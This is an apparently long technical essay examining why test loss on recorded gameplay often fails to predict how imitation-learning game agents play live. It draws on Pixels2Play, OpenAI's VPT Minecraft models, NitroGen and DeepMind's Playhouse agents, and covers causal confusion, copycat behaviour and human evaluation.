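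Perhaps the result can be explained without the public video. Malyshau's Cortex agent, which trained only on *Quake* and real key presses, showed a similar pattern when he drew 16 short clips instead of four from each stretch of recording. The more varied examples raised its offline accuracy score to 0.598, but its four live runs went no further than before, reaching waypoints 4, 5, 4 and 2. Four runs are too few to show that the agent got worse, but other games and pseudo-labels can't explain why it didn't improve.

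### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Overall preference can't distinguish these explanations, because they all predict roughly the same preference. Counting each kind of fault separately would be more informative, and the evaluators' rubric already has a category for unnatural movement.

| Explanation | What the pretrained model should show, compared with the label-only model |
|---|---|
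| Habits from other games | more unnatural movement, offset by fewer faults of other kinds |
| Too few videos | slightly fewer faults of most kinds, clear only in a much larger sample |
| Loss that ignores the mouse | lower keyboard loss, but similar mouse loss and as many aiming faults |
| Gains in other games | lower test loss on those games and little change on the four that people judged |
| Errors in the pseudo-labels | mistakes on the same keys that the IDM labels badly |

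The imported-habits hypothesis makes the most distinctive prediction, that the two models got similar verdicts because a real improvement and a real deterioration cancelled out. If unnatural movement didn't increase, that would cast serious doubt on the hypothesis. Testing this would take a fair amount of video. The label-only models averaged about 15 cases of unnatural movement each over 18 runs, and the pretrained model's count would have to be roughly double that to make chance an unlikely explanation.

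Calculating the test loss separately for each game, and for the mouse and the keyboard, would take less work because it requires no new play. It could quickly rule out two of the explanations. For example, if the loss on *DOOM* and *Quake* fell as much as the average, the mixture of games in the test set couldn't explain the missing gain.

A more direct test would change the pretraining video. The researchers could pretrain one model on footage of the games that people will judge and another on the same amount of footage from unrelated games, then fine-tune both in the same way. If the second model moved more unnaturally, that would be good evidence that it had picked up habits from the unrelated games. To rule out bad labels as the cause, the researchers could use recordings with known controls and compare pretraining on the real actions with pretraining on actions predicted by an IDM.

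Outsiders can't currently run even the less demanding checks easily. The model's code repository, elefant-ai's *Open Pixel2Play (P2P)*, offers the four label-only models for download but doesn't list pretrained-600M. Yue and colleagues did not release the public video, because they don't own the copyright, so anyone rebuilding the model would have to collect and label new video.

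## Input mismatch and copied actions in Pixels2Play

Like the pretrained model, earlier versions of Pixels2Play looked better offline than in the game. Their offline results were good, but they played badly for two more basic reasons. Live frames differed slightly from recorded ones, and the network had learned to repeat its previous action instead of choosing one based on the screen.

### Recorded frames and live frames

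Recorded frames lose detail when the player's computer compresses the video for upload, and again when the training code shrinks them to 192 by 192 pixels. Live frames are shrunk but not compressed. Yue and colleagues found that the network's predictions differed substantially between the two kinds of frame. Its offline results were deceptively good because the test recordings had been compressed in the same way as the training recordings, so the tests didn't measure its predictions on uncompressed frames.

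The team measured the gap by recording a small amount of uncompressed video, making compressed copies with different settings, and comparing the trained network's predictions on the original and the copies. The copies show the same moments as the original, so any difference in the predictions must come from the compression. The gap grew with heavier compression. It was smaller when the video stored colour as RGB (red, green and blue values) than as YUV, which separates brightness from colour. But NVIDIA's hardware video encoders support only YUV, so the team settled for a mixture of compression levels that balanced speed against picture quality.

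The training code and the live agent also shrank images differently. The training code used a function from PyTorch, a machine-learning library, while the live agent used one written in the programming language Rust. People could not tell the results apart, but the difference still added to the gap between training and live play. The team fixed this by making both programs use a resizing function whose output was identical bit for bit.

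Data augmentation, which alters training images at random so that the network learns to tolerate such changes, reduced the gap further. Yue and colleagues rotated each image by up to three degrees. They also shifted, recoloured, blurred or sharpened some images, or added noise to them. Augmentation worked as long as the compression was not too heavy, though some of the gap remained. Yue and colleagues report that it improved live play but give no scores comparing play with and without it, so it's unclear how much of the poor play came from the mismatch.

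A developer could catch this kind of failure without running the agent, by computing the test loss on a few uncompressed recordings resized with the live agent's own code. The test loss was misleading here because the team had computed it on images that differed from the agent's live input.

Recordings can also pair actions with the wrong frames. *Game-TARS* (2025), which describes ByteDance's game agent, reports that small delays in the recording system made key presses and mouse movements arrive later than the matching frames. A frame could then already show the result of the action paired with it. A network trained on such pairs can learn to infer the action from its result, as an inverse dynamics model does, but in live play the result isn't on the screen yet. This habit would still lower the loss on test recordings with the same delay. The ByteDance team corrected the timing by tracking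 the mouse cursor on the screen and matching its path to the recorded movements.

Pixels2Play had a smaller mismatch in its output. The network predicts a range of mouse movement, but the game needs an exact distance. The ranges are narrow for small movements and wide for large ones, so a fast turn could easily overshoot or fall short. Yue and colleagues now draw the distance from a bell curve fitted to people's mouse movements and cut off at the edges of the predicted range. They found that this made control smoother, and it can't have changed the test loss, because the network's predictions are the same.

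### Brake lights and copied actions

Even with identical images, a network can learn to predict actions from something that didn't cause them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. Suppose one network learns to drive from a view of the road and the dashboard, and another from the same view with the dashboard covered. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The first network can predict braking very well from the light, but when it drives, it won't brake for a pedestrian, because the light stays off until it brakes. The second network drives better, even though it has less information, because it has to predict braking from the road.

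They produced the same effect in the Atari game *Pong* by printing the previous action as a small number in the corner of the screen. The agent that saw the number had a lower validation loss than the one that didn't, but it scored fewer points. They also cited a driving agent that Wang and colleagues trained in *Grand Theft Auto V*. Giving it the car's past positions improved its validation score from 0.989 to 0.834 (lower is better), but its driving distance fell from 269 to 145, and people had to intervene more than twice as often. The results label the validation score "perplexity", but a perplexity can't be below 1, so it is probably the log loss.

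In games, the previous action is usually the easiest shortcut for a network to learn, because players hold keys down. In an invented ten-second recording at 20 frames a second, a player walks down a corridor for 100 frames, turns left for 20, and walks on for 80. A network that always repeats the player's last action is wrong on only two of the 200 frames, the one where the turn begins and the one where it ends, so it is 99% accurate. Another network predicts actions from the image of the corridor but starts and ends the turn three frames late, so it is wrong on six frames and 97% accurate.

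In live play, the second network turns the corner a little late. The first, which copies its previous action, starts by walking forward and keeps walking until it hits the wall. Suppose the agent instead picks actions at random in proportion to their probabilities. If the copying network gives turning a 1% probability on each frame, it will begin a turn after five seconds on average, wherever the corner is.

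Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) called this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. Their example is a car waiting at a red light. An agent that copies the driver's last action is wrong only on the frame when the light turns green, but its car never sets off. They expected the problem wherever actions are strongly correlated over time and the agent can work out the previous action from its input. Two consecutive frames are often enough for that, so an agent can still copy the previous action when it isn't given as an input.

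Their results from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, show that an agent with lower error on held-out data can earn less reward. Ordinary cloning, with two consecutive observations as input, had a test error of 0.00089 and earned a reward of 293. Wen and colleagues then trained a version that discards information about the previous action unless it helps to predict the next one. Its test error was 0.00948, more than ten times as high, but it earned 683. Both agents fell far short of the demonstrator's 1,780. The researchers also warned that their method had not yet brought a significant improvement when agents worked from images, as game agents do.

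In the *Game-TARS* recordings, more than 90% of actions repeat the previous one. The ByteDance team argues that these easy repeats dominate the ordinary loss, so the rarer moments when the action changes count for too little. The team therefore halved the weight of each further repeat in the training loss, so a key held for 20 frames counts as much as two frames instead of 20. Some earlier work deleted every frame on which the player did nothing, which also removed the moments when waiting was the right choice.

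### Whether more data solves the problem

Researchers disagree about what causes these failures, and the answer affects whether more data would help. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) argues that much of what people call causal confusion is really distribution shift. In the corridor example, the recording contains the information the network needs, and the network could lower its loss further by using the corner. If the player had reacted to something missing from the recording, such as a teammate's voice, the network could go wrong however much data it had. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* agrees with de Haan and colleagues about such cases.

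Yue and colleagues tested the effect of scale, starting with a toy braking task. At each step, a small network decides whether to brake based on five inputs: whether there is an obstacle, whether the brake was on at the previous step (the "brake light"), and three random numbers. The correct rule is to brake whenever there is an obstacle. But obstacles last for several steps, so the brake light predicts the right action almost as well. If an obstacle lasts 20 steps, the light is wrong only on the obstacle's first step and the first step after it is gone.

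The training data contains only correct braking. To see which rule a network had learned, the team measured

c = log p(brake | obstacle, light off) − log p(brake | no obstacle, light on)

A network that brakes with probability 0.9 in the first situation and 0.1 in the second scores 2.2. A network that follows the light reverses those probabilities and scores −2.2. A perfect network would score infinity. Networks with more layers learned the right rule faster, while a purely linear network made no progress, even though a linear rule solves the task.

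The linear result is surprising because a linear network should learn the right rule with enough training. Its log loss has no poor local minima where training could get stuck, and the data includes steps where the obstacle and the light imply different actions. Perhaps the runs were too short. The toy task is therefore better evidence that depth speeds up learning than that shallow networks can't learn the rule.

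### The causality score

In a real game, nobody can list the true causes of each action. For the full-sized models, Yue and colleagues instead measured how much the predictions depend on the images as opposed to the past actions. They replaced some of the frames in a recording with frames from other scenes in the same game, left the recorded actions alone, and checked how far the predictions moved. Their causality score is

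score(f) = Σ_b Σ_c KL( f(o_bc, a_bc) ‖ f(õ_bc, a_bc) )

Here f is the model, o the original images, õ the altered images and a the past actions. The sum runs over b, the recordings in a batch, and c, the equal chunks of each recording, with one comparison at the end of each chunk. Every frame has the same fixed chance of replacement. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two sets of probabilities are:

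KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_a P(a) log( P(a) / Q(a) )

For example, suppose a model gives "turn" a probability of 0.8 and "go straight" 0.2 with the original images, and the reverse with the altered ones. The divergence between the two predictions is 0.83. A model that only copies the last action makes the same prediction with either set of images, so its divergence is 0.

The score rose with model size and with the amount of data, except when there were only 30 million training frames. Yue and colleagues compared the saved models with the lowest test loss from each training run. Their project page describes scale as a practical and robust solution to causal confusion.

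That claim goes further than the causality score can show, because the score measures how much an agent relies on images, not whether it reasons about them correctly. The dashboard light in de Haan and colleagues' example is part of the image, so a car that brakes only when the light is on could get a high score. An agent that works out its previous action from the movement between frames and repeats it could also score highly. Replacing frames at random also makes the video jump between scenes in a way no game does, so a large reaction to that might not mean much.

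The score also kept rising after the test loss had begun to worsen. At some points in training, a 600M model trained on only 30 million different frames scored higher than the same model trained on 500 million. Yue and colleagues conclude that a model that relies more on images does not always generalise better. Growing confidence may partly explain the rising score. If the probabilities in the example above were 0.99 and 0.01 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, the same reversal would give a divergence of 4.5, over five times as much. Networks often become overconfident when they memorise their training data, so the score can rise even if the model uses the screen no better.

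The team also did not test whether a higher score means better play among models of the same size. The larger models had higher scores and fewer visible faults, but they also had lower test losses, so the score adds little to test loss as a way of comparing them.

Scale doesn't help with every kind of causal confusion. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied a small network that learns to correct a robot's main model from a person's interventions. If the small network receives the main model's action as an input, it can cancel that action and try to learn the whole task by itself. They proved that no amount of data removes this shortcut, and fixed the problem by leaving the input out. They regard causal confusion in general as an ongoing risk, because each known case has needed its own fix or an expert to consult during play.

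### Why the model gets its past actions anyway

The first version of Pixels2Play masked past actions so that the model could not copy them. Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that offline metrics had looked good but live play was poor until they added this masking.

Masking past actions hid information the agent sometimes needed. In *Need for Speed*, the player can shift into gear at any time during the countdown to a race. If the countdown lasts 60 frames and players are equally likely to shift on any of them, the chance that someone who hasn't shifted yet will do so on the next frame rises from 1 in 60 at the start to certainty at the end. An agent that can't tell whether it has already shifted can only use 1 in 60 throughout, so more than a third of the time it would reach the end of the countdown without shifting. The team found the masked model adequate in practice but planned to restore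 the past actions once they had more data and larger models.

The 2026 model does receive its past actions. It still copied them heavily when the team had little training data, or when the main network predicted key presses directly instead of passing its output to a small separate decoder. With the decoder and the full dataset, it copied much less, so it could keep the more humanlike play that past actions produce. People keep going in one direction for several seconds or pause to look around, while a version of the model without past actions kept changing what it did.

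This makes sense when two actions are equally good. An agent at a fork might give left and right a probability of 0.5 each. If it picks again on every frame and cannot tell what it chose before, it will switch back and forth. If it knows it has just gone left, it can keep going left. A person would also repeat the last action here, so a model that never did would look wrong.

The evidence that the play looks more human is a set of side-by-side videos, with no blind ratings or fault counts. It would be useful to know whether the model holds keys longer than people do. Wen and colleagues used a suitable test that measures how well a simple network can predict an agent's next action from its previous ones. In all six of their simulated robot tasks, the imitators were more predictable than the demonstrators.

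An agent can also repeat its past actions too little. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) applied a similar test to robot policies. Older policies, which output a single best action, depended on past actions more than the demonstrators did. Newer diffusion policies, which build an action from random noise, depended on them much less than the demonstrators did, even though they received a long history. A good imitator should repeat actions as much as people do, so it isn't obviously right to remove past actions or to maximize reliance on images.

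Training can also make a policy rely on history that the task doesn't require. *WorldToken* (2026) reports that 50 robot policies trained with ten steps of history all succeeded less often when they received only one or two steps. Training policies on short histories from the start recovered much of the lost success rate.

### Correction data

The human corrections that Yue and colleagues collected make up less than 1% of the labelled data, at most about 83 hours. In each one, a person steered a stuck or misbehaving agent back to a normal position, then returned control to it.

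The team computed the loss only on the person's actions in these recordings, because training on the agent's actions would have taught the model to repeat the agent's mistakes. The corrections were meant to address distribution shift by showing the model what to do in situations that it reaches but skilled players usually don't. They may also discourage copying. When a person takes over from an agent that is walking into a wall, the past actions are all "forward" but the correct next action is different, which is rare in ordinary recordings.

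A small amount of correction can make a large difference. On a robot task of inserting a plug into a socket, Guo and colleagues raised the success rate from 10% to 53% with two hours of human data, though they used it to train a separate correcting network. Yue and colleagues don't compare Pixels2Play with and without its corrections, so the effect of the corrections on its play is unknown. The corrections evidently did not stop the smallest model from getting stuck, since it did so in all five of Malyshau's *Quake* runs.

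## Minecraft models ranked in opposite orders by two test sets

The Pixels2Play test recordings were misleading partly because their images differed from those the agent received in live play. OpenAI researchers encountered a larger version of this problem in 2022, when they trained agents on web video of the building game *Minecraft*. They measured the test loss of their three models on two sets of recordings, one from the web and one from paid players, and the models ranked in opposite orders on the two sets.

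*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) reported the first agent that could craft diamond tools in *Minecraft* with an ordinary mouse and keyboard. That agent needed reinforcement learning as well as imitation, but the models in the appendix's comparison of test sets learned only by imitation. The team found no consistent link between loss and results in later evaluations, and wrote that this "often made progress slow and hard-won".

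### The two sets of recordings

The researchers searched the web for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" and found about 270,000 hours of video. An image classifier removed other game modes and footage with logos or a picture of the player's face, leaving about 70,000 hours. An inverse dynamics model (IDM) supplied pseudo-labels.

The IDM's training data came from people paid $20 an hour to play a version of the game that recorded their controls. The agents' pretraining did not include these 1,962 hours, so the recordings could also serve as a test set.

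| | Web video | Paid players' recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels | inferred by the IDM | recorded from the controls |
| Images | from many players' computers | from the game engine used in the live tests |
| Play | mostly tutorials and playthroughs for an audience | ordinary play, plus sessions spent collecting wood |

The three models differed in layer width and had 71 million, 248 million and 500 million parameters. In the live test, each agent started in a new world and played for an hour, or 72,000 actions, while the researchers counted what it collected and crafted. A *Minecraft* player hits trees to get logs, turns them into planks and uses those to make a crafting table, which is needed to make most tools.

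### The reversal

| | Loss on web video, best to worst | Loss on paid players' recordings, best to worst | Crafting in the live game, best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.5B, 248M, 71M | 71M, 248M, 0.5B | 71M, 248M, 0.5B |
| After fine-tuning | not compared | 0.5B, 248M, 71M | 0.5B, 248M, 71M |

Before fine-tuning, the smallest model made some wooden tools, which the largest never did. But none of the models played well. The largest made an average of 0.19 crafting tables an hour, while the paid players made 5.44.

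Baker and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on about 420 hours of recordings in which paid players had ten minutes to build a basic house. After fine-tuning, the largest model had the lowest loss and did best in the live game. A developer choosing by web loss would therefore have picked the worst of the three models to use without fine-tuning, but the best one to fine-tune.

With only three models, a test set has a one-in-six chance of matching the live order by luck, and the same chance of reversing it. The rankings alone are therefore weak evidence, and how much weight they deserve depends largely on whether there is a good explanation for them.

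### Visual peculiarities of web video

Baker and colleagues suggest that the larger models had fitted the look of web video too closely. They don't name particular visual features, but blur could be one. If one channel's videos are slightly blurred and its owner likes to dig straight down, a large network could learn to expect digging whenever the picture is blurred. This would lower its loss on other videos from that channel but would not help it in the live game.

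The best evidence for this account is that after only a few steps of fine-tuning on house-building, the models' loss on the other paid players' recordings had dropped, and the larger models now had the lowest loss. That makes sense if the larger models had already learned more about playing *Minecraft* and only had to adjust to how the game looked.

However, the house-building recordings resembled that test set in more than appearance, since paid players made both and both had real action labels. Perhaps the larger models had learned to reproduce the IDM's mistakes on web video, which would lower their loss on pseudo-labels and raise it on real key presses. A little fine-tuning could correct that too. The IDM identified 90.6% of key presses correctly on recordings from paid players, but its accuracy on web video could have been lower.

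There is a theoretical guarantee for pseudo-labels, but it doesn't settle the matter. *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* shows that, with unlimited video and a sufficiently expressive network,

average KL(player ‖ agent) ≤ average KL(perfect IDM ‖ trained IDM)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. On average, then, the agent's predictions differ from the players' behaviour by no more than the IDM's labels differ from those of a perfect IDM. The proof assumes that the labelled recordings and the unlabelled video come from the same distribution, which is doubtful for paid players and web videos. The guarantee also covers only situations that the players reach.

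One visual setting, brightness, counts against the researchers' account because it made the live tests look more like online videos than like the paid players' game. Brightness was set to 2 in the live tests, which Baker and colleagues describe as very common in online videos, and fixed at 0 in the paid players' game.

What the players were doing also mattered. The researchers separately fine-tuned the largest model on about 3,000 hours of web video showing the first minutes of a new game. The table shows the model's output after fine-tuning as a multiple of its output before.

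| Fine-tuning recordings | Logs | Planks | Crafting tables | All crafting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-game web video | 4.3 | 6.1 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| House-building by paid players | 7 | 59 | 213 | 59 |

The early-game video came from the web and had pseudo-labels, so neither a new appearance nor better labels can explain the gains in the first row. The house-building data helped far more, which fits the visual explanation, but its players also often spent their first two minutes making tools, which may have contributed. Similarly, the paid players' test set may have matched the live results partly because it included so much wood collecting, the first step in nearly all crafting.

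Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by measuring loss, without training new models. They could replay the paid players' games with the brightness and compression of web video and check whether the larger models' loss improves. If it doesn't, they could compare each model's loss on real labels and pseudo-labels for the same frames, using recordings that the IDM was not trained on.

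### Unequal training

The three models differed in training as well as size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. The largest model was trained for 30 passes through the web video, and the other two for 15. The learning rate, batch size and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) increased with model size. Each result comes from a single training run, because repeating the runs would have cost too much. Training the largest model alone took about nine days on 720 graphics processors.

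The extra passes probably don't explain why the largest model played worse, though the other settings are harder to rule out. The largest model's play levelled off about a third of the way through training and didn't notably decline afterwards, so stopping at 15 passes would have changed little. The extra passes also can't explain why the 71M model did better than the 248M model, since both were trained for 15. They may account for some of the largest model's higher loss on the paid players' recordings, because that loss began to rise after the seventh pass.

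### The wrong recordings or the wrong measure

If the test recordings don't resemble the live game, a developer can collect better recordings and keep using test loss. But if test loss doesn't measure something that matters in play, new recordings won't help much, and the developer has to run the agent. The *Minecraft* results show some of both problems.

Loss on recordings from the right game engine ranked the three model sizes correctly, but it was much less useful for tracking one model through training. The 0.5B model's play stayed about the same as it trained, even though its loss on web video kept falling and its loss on the paid players' recordings started to rise.

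Web loss was a better guide to how well a model would play after fine-tuning, both across model sizes and over the course of training. When Baker and colleagues took models saved at different points in training and fine-tuned them on house-building, the later ones, which had lower web loss, generally crafted more. The right test set therefore depends on whether the developer plans to fine-tune the model before using it.

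The pretrained Pixels2Play model had a lower test loss, but people showed no clear preference for its play. This is harder to explain by the choice of recordings, because the model had already been fine-tuned and its loss was measured on real key presses in the games it was built to play.

In *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024) offer a different explanation for the weak link some studies found between validation loss and quality of play. They point out that those studies trained repeatedly on a fixed set of recordings, which allows overfitting. They argue that loss is a good proxy when a network sees each example only once, and cite a finding that language models can train on the same data up to four times with negligible harm; the VPT models trained on theirs 15 or 30 times.

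The rise in loss after the seventh pass fits this explanation. But the largest model's loss on held-out web video kept falling, so it was still learning things that applied to new videos. Fresh web video would also share the peculiarities of the old, and a model could learn them in a single pass. Avoiding repetition might have reduced the problem but probably wouldn't have removed it.

### Items obtained and human preference

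The live results are counts of items. Baker and colleagues did not ask anyone which model played better, though VPT later became a baseline in a contest with human judges.

The game counts items automatically, which makes thousands of hours of testing practical, but the counts can be a poor measure of sensible play. The largest model made 0.19 crafting tables an hour before fine-tuning and 213 times as many afterwards, or about 40 an hour, which is more than seven times the paid players' rate. A player can keep using the same table, so most of those 40 were probably pointless. Someone watching might well prefer an agent that made one table and then built something.

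### Later pretraining on web video

Teams that train on web video can also measure how accurate their action labels are. In VPT, the IDM's predictions kept improving with more labelled data, up to the full 1,962 hours. But when the researchers trained agents on labels from different IDMs, training the IDM on more than about 100 hours made little or no difference to the agents' crafting.

For *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) collected videos in which the player displays a picture of a game controller that lights up with each press. They trained a network to read actions from this picture instead of inferring them from gameplay. On recordings from six games where the true inputs were known, the network read buttons with 96% accuracy and joystick positions with an R² of 0.84, where 1 would be perfect. The resulting dataset has 40,000 hours from more than 1,000 games.

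The researchers covered the on-screen controller before training the agent. Otherwise the agent could have read each action from the picture, which would have given it a very low test loss but left it unable to play a live game without the display.

They also removed segments in which the player was inactive more than half the time, because the model had predicted inaction too often. Baker and colleagues had seen the same problem in early VPT agents, which often did nothing on more than 95% of frames, compared with 35% for people. Removing idle frames from the training data generally increased crafting. If a team also removes them from the test recordings, the losses before and after are no longer comparable. Idle frames are presumably easy to predict, so the average loss could rise even though the agent plays better.

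Magne and colleagues had NitroGen play 30 tasks in ten games, and people judged whether each attempt succeeded. To test the value of pretraining, they pretrained the model without one game, fine-tuned it on that game and compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same data. Across different amounts of data, pretraining raised task completion by an average of 10% in a top-down dungeon game and 25% in a 3D role-playing game. With only 30 hours of recordings from the 3D game, it raised completion by 52% for combat, 25% for navigation and 5% for tasks specific to that game.

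This may help explain why pretraining produced no visible gain in Pixels2Play, which already had 8,300 hours of labelled recordings. Pretraining in general skills such as fighting and moving around helps a model more when it has only 30 hours of recordings to learn them from.

Accurate labels evidently don't guarantee good play in an unfamiliar game. Without fine-tuning, NitroGen has done poorly in other researchers' tests. In Malyshau's five *Quake* runs from the start of the level, it killed no enemies and its median run reached only waypoint 1, the same as the smallest Pixels2Play model. He had to translate its gamepad controls to a keyboard and mouse, and did not provide a jump button. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) reports a mean score of 0.064 for NitroGen across five other games. Eight general-purpose commercial vision-language models scored between 0.191 and 0.473.

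Choi and colleagues pretrained a model on desktop games and then fine-tuned it for robot tasks. They compared 259 hours of human recordings with the same recordings plus about 1,000 hours of pseudo-labelled YouTube play. The robot tasks came from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and CANVAS, which tests navigation in simulation.

| Pretraining on games | Success on LIBERO | Success on CANVAS |
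|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 75.3% |
| Human recordings | 96.6% | 75.3% |
| Human recordings and pseudo-labelled video | 92.2% | 83.3% |

The same pseudo-labels lowered success on tasks with the arm and raised it in navigation, so a single figure for label accuracy could not have predicted both results. The researchers suggest that handling objects depends on precise human examples, while navigation depends more on high-level planning than on precise control.

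The models' training losses also did not reliably predict their success rates. During fine-tuning, the model pretrained on human recordings had a consistently lower training loss than the one without game pretraining, on both robot-arm and navigation tasks. It succeeded more often with the robot arm, but its overall success rate in navigation was the same, because it did better on some routes and worse on others. With misleading instructions in a simulated gallery, for example, it succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 53% for the model without game pretraining.

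## Test loss and human verdicts on DeepMind's Playhouse agents

Baker and colleagues counted what their *Minecraft* agents made, without asking people to judge the play. Between 2020 and 2022, a DeepMind team used human judges to evaluate agents that carry out typed, everyday instructions in a simulated house. Across four papers, the team compared these verdicts with test loss and automatic tests.

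The judges decided whether an agent had followed an instruction or answered a question correctly. They did not rate its style or how human it looked, so an agent that bumped into walls on its way to the right toy could still succeed. The verdicts show which agents people found more capable, but people might enjoy playing with other agents more.

### Training against a discriminator

For *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2020) recorded pairs of people in the Playroom, a virtual room with randomly arranged toys and furniture. One player, the setter, looked around and typed a request, such as to lift a particular toy or name its colour. The other, the solver, controlled a robot that could walk, look around, grab things and type replies. The team collected 610,608 episodes of up to two minutes and set aside a tenth for validation.

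The simplest agent learned by behavioural cloning alone. Another was also trained to tell whether an instruction matched the images and whether a named object was in view. Two more agents were also trained with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016.

GAIL trains two networks against each other. The discriminator receives about a second of play, along with the instruction, and estimates the probability D that a person was playing. The agent acts in the live room and receives a reward of −ln(1 − D) at each step. The reward is 2.30 when D is 90% and 0.11 when D is 10%. The discriminator continues to train on telling agent and human apart as the agent improves.

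GAIL directly addresses distribution shift, because the agent practises in situations its own actions lead to and is rewarded more for returning to ones that look human. But GAIL needed cloning as a starting point. On the simple task of putting a named object on a bed, an agent trained without cloning never improved on its initial random behaviour.

During GAIL practice, a copy of the agent played the setter. The copy's early requests were often impossible to carry out, so the last agent in the table below spent half its practice with replays of human setters instead. The scripted tasks are six simple tests, such as lifting an object or counting, that the game engine scores automatically. The table shows the average of their published scores.

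| Agent | Test loss on movement | Scripted tasks (average, out of 1) | Success according to human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | lower | 0.28 | 20.1% |
| Cloning and extra exercises | lower | 0.45 | 37.3% |
| Cloning, extra exercises and GAIL | higher | 0.52 | 46.8% |
| The same, with replayed setters | higher | 0.57 | 57.0% |
| People | not applicable | 0.80 | over 90% |

Both GAIL agents predicted human actions worse than both agents without GAIL, but the judges rated them higher. A developer choosing by test loss would have picked an agent that succeeded at most 37% of the time, although another succeeded 57% of the time. The judges watched around 10,000 videos per agent, so chance can't explain differences this large. When people gave the best agent instructions live, it succeeded 59.0% of the time, about the same as on video.

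A network trained against a discriminator as well as to predict actions usually predicts them somewhat less accurately, so it isn't surprising that GAIL raised the test loss. Despite the higher loss, people rated the agents trained with GAIL higher.

The size of the loss difference is harder to interpret, because the agents may have chosen actions at different rates. The GAIL agents chose 15 actions a second and repeated each one. For agents without GAIL, the team had tried both 15 and 30 a second, and 30 worked better. If the rates in the comparison differed, the losses are not strictly comparable, since a player's next action is easier to predict a thirtieth of a second ahead than a fifteenth. This could account for some of the gap in loss, but it wouldn't affect the judges' verdicts.

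To automate the judging, the team also trained a network to predict the judges' verdicts from video. Its balanced accuracy on individual episodes by the best agent was only 62%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing scores 50%. Yet the network's predicted success rates for whole agents closely followed the judges' rates, with an R² of 0.92. A measure can be poor at judging single episodes and still rank agents well if its errors average out. The errors in test loss evidently didn't, since it ranked the agents without GAIL above those with it.

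### Data, model size and early stopping

In the second paper, *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), the team moved to the Playhouse, which has several rooms and longer episodes of five minutes. They dropped GAIL and trained a new agent, MIA, using behavioral cloning and the task of matching instructions to images. People judged MIA successful in more than 70% of live interactions.

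To test the effect of scale, the team varied the training data from a sixteenth of the full set to all 275,676 episodes, and the agents' size from 5 million to 121 million parameters. It repeated the training with three random seeds.

| Change | Total test loss | Success according to people |
|---|---|---|
| More data | lower | higher |
| Larger model | little difference | higher |
| Stopping training at the lowest test loss | lowest in that run | lower |

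Test loss was a good guide to the value of more data. It was nearly useless for choosing a model size, because people saw a clear improvement from larger models while the total loss barely changed.

Part of the problem was that the total loss combined the losses for movement, language and matching instructions to images. Larger models predicted movement better, but models of every size soon began to overfit on language and matching, which hid the improvement in the total. A developer who looked at the movement loss separately would have had a better idea of which model to choose.

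The early-stopping result is stronger evidence against relying on test loss. Many developers stop training when test loss reaches its minimum because they assume that anything learned later is memorisation. The Playhouse team instead trained every agent for 5 billion steps, by which time scores on the scripted tasks had levelled off. It then compared these agents with versions saved at the lowest test loss. The early versions did worse with human judges and on scripted tasks "without exception".

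This comparison is cleaner than the one with GAIL because the two saved models in each pair used the same network, data and training method, and differed only in the amount of training.

One possible reason is that the total loss could reach its minimum while the agent was still getting better at moving. By the end of training, the language and matching losses had started to rise, while the movement loss had flattened with little or no sign of overfitting.

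Overconfidence, which tends to grow with longer training, could also have played a part. The log loss punishes a confident mistake very heavily, but in play a confident mistake is no worse than a hesitant one. Suppose an agent answers ten questions:

| Invented figures | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the right answer | 0.6 on all ten | 0.99 on nine, 0.001 on one |
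| Average log loss | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Expected right answers, picking at random by probability | 6.0 | 8.9 |

The late version's loss is more than a third higher, but it gets nearly three more questions right. Almost all of its loss comes from a single answer. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents* doesn't test this explanation, but *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* describes a similar pattern in some robot policies, whose held-out loss rose while their actions improved.

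The lowest test loss was the wrong point to stop training, but this does not mean that overfitting is good for an agent. More data reduced overfitting and improved the agents at the same time.

### Idle steps and decisive actions

Players in the Playhouse recordings idled 69% of the time on average, and at least 91% in the idlest quarter of the data. The third paper, *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022), argues that this is a large part of why test loss is misleading. Test loss averages over all steps, so an idle step counts as much as a grasp, even though a single grasp may decide whether the agent succeeds.

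The team's example is a T-maze, a corridor that ends in a left turn and a right turn. Only the choice at the junction matters. Suppose the run takes 100 steps, 99 of them in the corridor, and the agent is told which way to turn. An agent that doesn't walk forward in the corridor only pauses for a step.

| Invented figures | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of walking forward, each corridor step | 0.99 | 0.98 |
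| Probability of the correct turn | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Average log loss | 0.0169 | 0.0205 |
| Pauses per run | 1 | 2 |
| Runs that reach the goal | 50% | 95% |

Agent A ignores the instruction and guesses, but its loss is 18% lower than agent B's. B's loss would be higher than A's even without the wrong turn, because B pauses once more on the way.

The imbalance is greater in the Playhouse. The average instruction took about 39 seconds to complete, or 583 steps at 15 a second. If an agent standing in front of the toy it has been told to lift gives the grasp a probability of 0.1 on each step, it picks up the toy in well under a second on average. A second agent that gives the grasp a probability of 0.001 takes more than a minute. If the recorded player grasped once, this difference adds only 0.008 to the second agent's average loss. The second agent could offset this by raising its probability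 of idling from 0.950 to 0.961 on the steps where the player idled.

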